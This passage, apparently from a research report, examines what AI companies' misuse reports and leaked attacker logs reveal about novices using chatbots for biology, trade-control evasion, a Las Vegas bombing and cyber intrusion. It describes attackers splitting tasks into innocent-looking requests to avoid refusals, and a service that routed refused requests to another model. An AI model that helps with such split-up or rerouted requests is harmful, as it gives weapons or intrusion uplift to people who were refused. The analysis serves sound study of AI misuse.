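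The users in the report's five biology cases were working scientists, not novices, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, the developers of a research service set it up to send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so they had no need to split those requests up.

Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report and warns that they aren't typical. A novice who gives up after a first refusal would be unlikely to appear in a report like this, so it doesn't show that novices don't try to misuse AI for biology.

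A task can consist of harmless-looking parts without anyone deliberately splitting it up to fool a model. In a case involving military supplies, someone used Claude to help buy goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. The requests concerned prices, suppliers and tender documents, and Anthropic says each one seemed mundane. Buying goods normally involves many small enquiries, so the work was already divided into small requests.

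### The Las Vegas explosion

The records contain few physical attacks. In one widely reported case, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven other people.

Las Vegas police announced a few days later that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. Their account doesn't show that he split up his questions to avoid a refusal. The questions they described concerned separate parts of the plan, but people normally ask a chatbot about one thing at a time. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

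The US Army identified Livelsberger as a serving Special Forces soldier, and he had far more weapons experience than most civilians, so he was not a novice in the relevant sense. But an official from the federal agency that investigates explosives said the device was less sophisticated than investigators would expect from someone with his military experience.

The case therefore can't show that a chatbot enabled someone without expertise to build a weapon. It isn't good evidence that expertise was necessary either, because the device was crude. If the answers were also easy to find with a search engine, the chatbot may only have saved the attacker some time.

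### Who ends up in the records

Talos and OALABS could study these logs because attackers made mistakes that exposed them. Careless attackers are more likely to expose their logs, so the logs aren't a fair sample, and neither are the weapons programmes that historians know about. Careless attackers can still be skilled, and Talos did find some very capable operators, but the logs aren't a sound basis for estimating what share of attackers are novices.

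AI companies can detect attackers who never expose their logs, but only if something in the conversations reveals them. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones can make each exchange look innocent. An attacker who splits up a task well is therefore among the least likely to appear in a company's records. Those records probably understate how often attackers split up tasks, and the successful attackers missing from them may be more skilled than those who appear.

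An attacker's prior skill is also hard to judge from what they produced. Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who carried it out, because AI can do so much of the work. An impressive attack could therefore come from an expert or from a novice whom AI helped. The instructions that attackers type to the AI are better evidence, since they show what the attacker asked about, noticed and misunderstood, but investigators don't always have them. In the case of the French-speaking data thief, Talos recovered instruction files, tools and results but no conversations.

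Even a complete log doesn't show what the attacker could have done without AI. One operator in Talos' report got into hundreds of computers by trying blank, default and weak passwords, and at one time had 582 machines connected to a system for mining cryptocurrency. The operator used AI for other work on their servers, but the recovered conversations don't directly connect AI to the mining tools. If AI didn't contribute to those tools, the operator reached that scale without its help. An account that mentioned only the AI logs and the 582 machines would make AI's contribution look large.
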